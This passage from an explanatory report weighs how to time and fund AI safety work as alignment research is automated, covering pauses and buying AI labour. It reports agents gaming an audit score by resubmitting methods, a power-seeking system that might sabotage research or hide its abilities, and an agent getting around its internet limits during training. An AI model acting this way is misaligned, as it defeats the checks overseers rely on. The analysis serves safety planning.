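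Even so, the result suggests that paying people to work on faults of this kind will soon be poor value. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips they used for training, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet was working directly to raise the audit score used for this comparison, and the audit covered only the ten faults. The test therefore doesn't show that Sonnet could replace Anthropic's own safety training.

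A monitor found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. However, the model that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

The agents also depended on tests that quickly showed whether a fix had worked. Some dangerous faults may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test, and others may appear only after a system has worked for days. Chen and colleagues warn that safety could therefore improve more slowly than capability, even with automated researchers working on both.

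### Checking work that people can't easily judge

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes research that people can check with experiments or mathematics from research they can check only by thinking about it. Experiments can show whether a training method makes a model lie less often. But it is partly a conceptual question whether honesty in today's tests is good evidence of how a system powerful enough to take over would behave, and people have a poor record of settling such questions.

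His plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways to check the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes they had missed. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a system's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields could use the system to reproduce those results.

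Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance of working but could fail. A power-seeking system might sabotage the research or hide its ability to do it. Even with trustworthy systems, a company might not provide enough time, staff or computing power. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could also mislead people without any sabotage. If developers reward research that looks right to human reviewers, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

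The errors could also be related. Suppose each of five safety tests has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times, but if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, all five could miss it one time in five. Bowkis and colleagues expect related errors to be more common with automated researchers, since many would be copies of the same model.

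In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but a company that wrongly judges an AI system safe might release it before anyone finds the error, and the harm could be irreversible. This is a strong reason to pay for better checks now. People need to know how far they can trust automated safety research before they rely on it, and they can't learn that just by having the same systems produce more of it.

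### Saving money to buy AI labour

Falling prices are a reason to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability is falling about tenfold a year. If that continued, $1 million saved for two years would buy a hundred times as much AI labour of the same quality. No ordinary investment grows that fast, and better systems would also be available by then.

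The plan works only if a company is willing to sell. Chan and colleagues note that companies first use the relevant systems internally. During an intelligence explosion, a company might gain more from using its computing power for its own research than from selling it. It might also deny outsiders access for security reasons. Safety researchers would then have to use older, much weaker systems.

A funder would also have to act very quickly. Grantmakers are already short of time, and a fund that needed six months to choose projects could miss much of the acceleration.

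Money saved for later could buy only a limited amount in any case. Philanthropic funders expect to give only a little over 1 percent of what the leading companies may be investing in 2026. If those companies firmly committed 1 percent of their resources to safety, they could therefore provide almost as much as all the philanthropic funders together. Outsiders would have to check that the companies kept the promise and didn't count ordinary product work as safety research.

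Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could allocate computing power to safety research. They also suggest advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for something before it exists. Such agreements take time to negotiate, and companies have more reason to sign before they know how valuable the reserved computing power will be. A donor who plans to buy AI labour later should therefore try to secure access now.

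### Buying time by slowing down

Slowing AI development gives safety researchers more time. A three-month pause today would let 1,000 people do 250 researcher-years of safety work. The same pause after automation, with 20,000 automated researchers working on safety, would allow 5,000 researcher-years. This is a reason to save a pause until late, and Bostrom's models gave the same result. But it holds only if safety research continues while work on new capabilities stops, which is hard to arrange because much of the best safety research uses the newest systems.

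Ord mentions compulsory pauses when systems reach set levels of ability. These would give people time to study each system before companies built a much stronger one.

Companies stopped some work in 2026, mostly for a few weeks. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

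In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The company then announced a broader pause in training its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. These pauses gave the companies time to fix particular security problems, but a few weeks would be too short for research that takes years.

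Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more lasting arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Having evaluators inside companies doesn't by itself slow development.

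The main objection is that a careful company would lose its lead to a less careful one. Carlsmith accepts in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that a company acting alone can pause only as long as its lead lasts, unless it is willing to fall behind. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

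Carlsmith argues that rivalry between countries doesn't always make racing the best choice. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60 percent if a rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you have reason to rush too, but if you expect it to hold back, you may prefer to do the same, because rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 percent. Credible promises and inspections are valuable because each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

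The example fails if one country thinks the danger is negligible, because that country may rush whatever the other does. An agreement could also concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Carlsmith therefore supports building the ability to slow down but doesn't insist that every use of it would be worthwhile. He also thinks safety research should continue, since even a successful pause only provides time to do it.

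### Which spending suits which speed?

In the table below, "slow" means AI progress continues at roughly today's pace for decades. "Fast" means several years of progress happen in each year, and "very fast" means they happen in a few months. In the "fast" and "very fast" cases, the acceleration starts within the next few years. The entries are judgements based on the arguments above, because nobody has measured these values.

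| Spending today | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training new safety researchers | Gains value, because they can work for decades | Loses some value, because few become senior in time | Loses most of its value |
| Human research on faults that tests can measure | Keeps some value, though later work will be better informed | Loses value as AI does it more cheaply | Loses most of its value |
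| Ways to check automated safety research | Useful but less urgent | Gains value | Gains most, if ready beforehand |
| Savings for buying AI labour | Gain value as prices fall | Gain most, if companies sell | Lose most of their value without guaranteed access |
| Agreements that reserve computing power for safety | Less urgent | Gain value | Gain most, if signed beforehand |
| Tools and agreements for slowing down | Useful if a danger appears | Gain value | Gain most, if ready beforehand |

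When the acceleration starts matters as well as how fast it is. Even a very fast acceleration would leave plenty of time to train people first if it began in 2045, so someone who expects an intelligence explosion could still have good reason to fund doctoral students.

Nobody knows which column will apply. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should choose a portfolio of work that accounts for this uncertainty instead of planning around a single date. For a large funder, that could mean paying for checks and access agreements now, continuing to train some people, and keeping some money in reserve.

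Spending too early is a smaller mistake than spending too late. If a funder pays for better checks and progress turns out to be slow, researchers will still be able to use most of them, although they could probably have built better ones later. If the funder saves all its money and progress turns out to be very fast, it may find nothing useful to buy.
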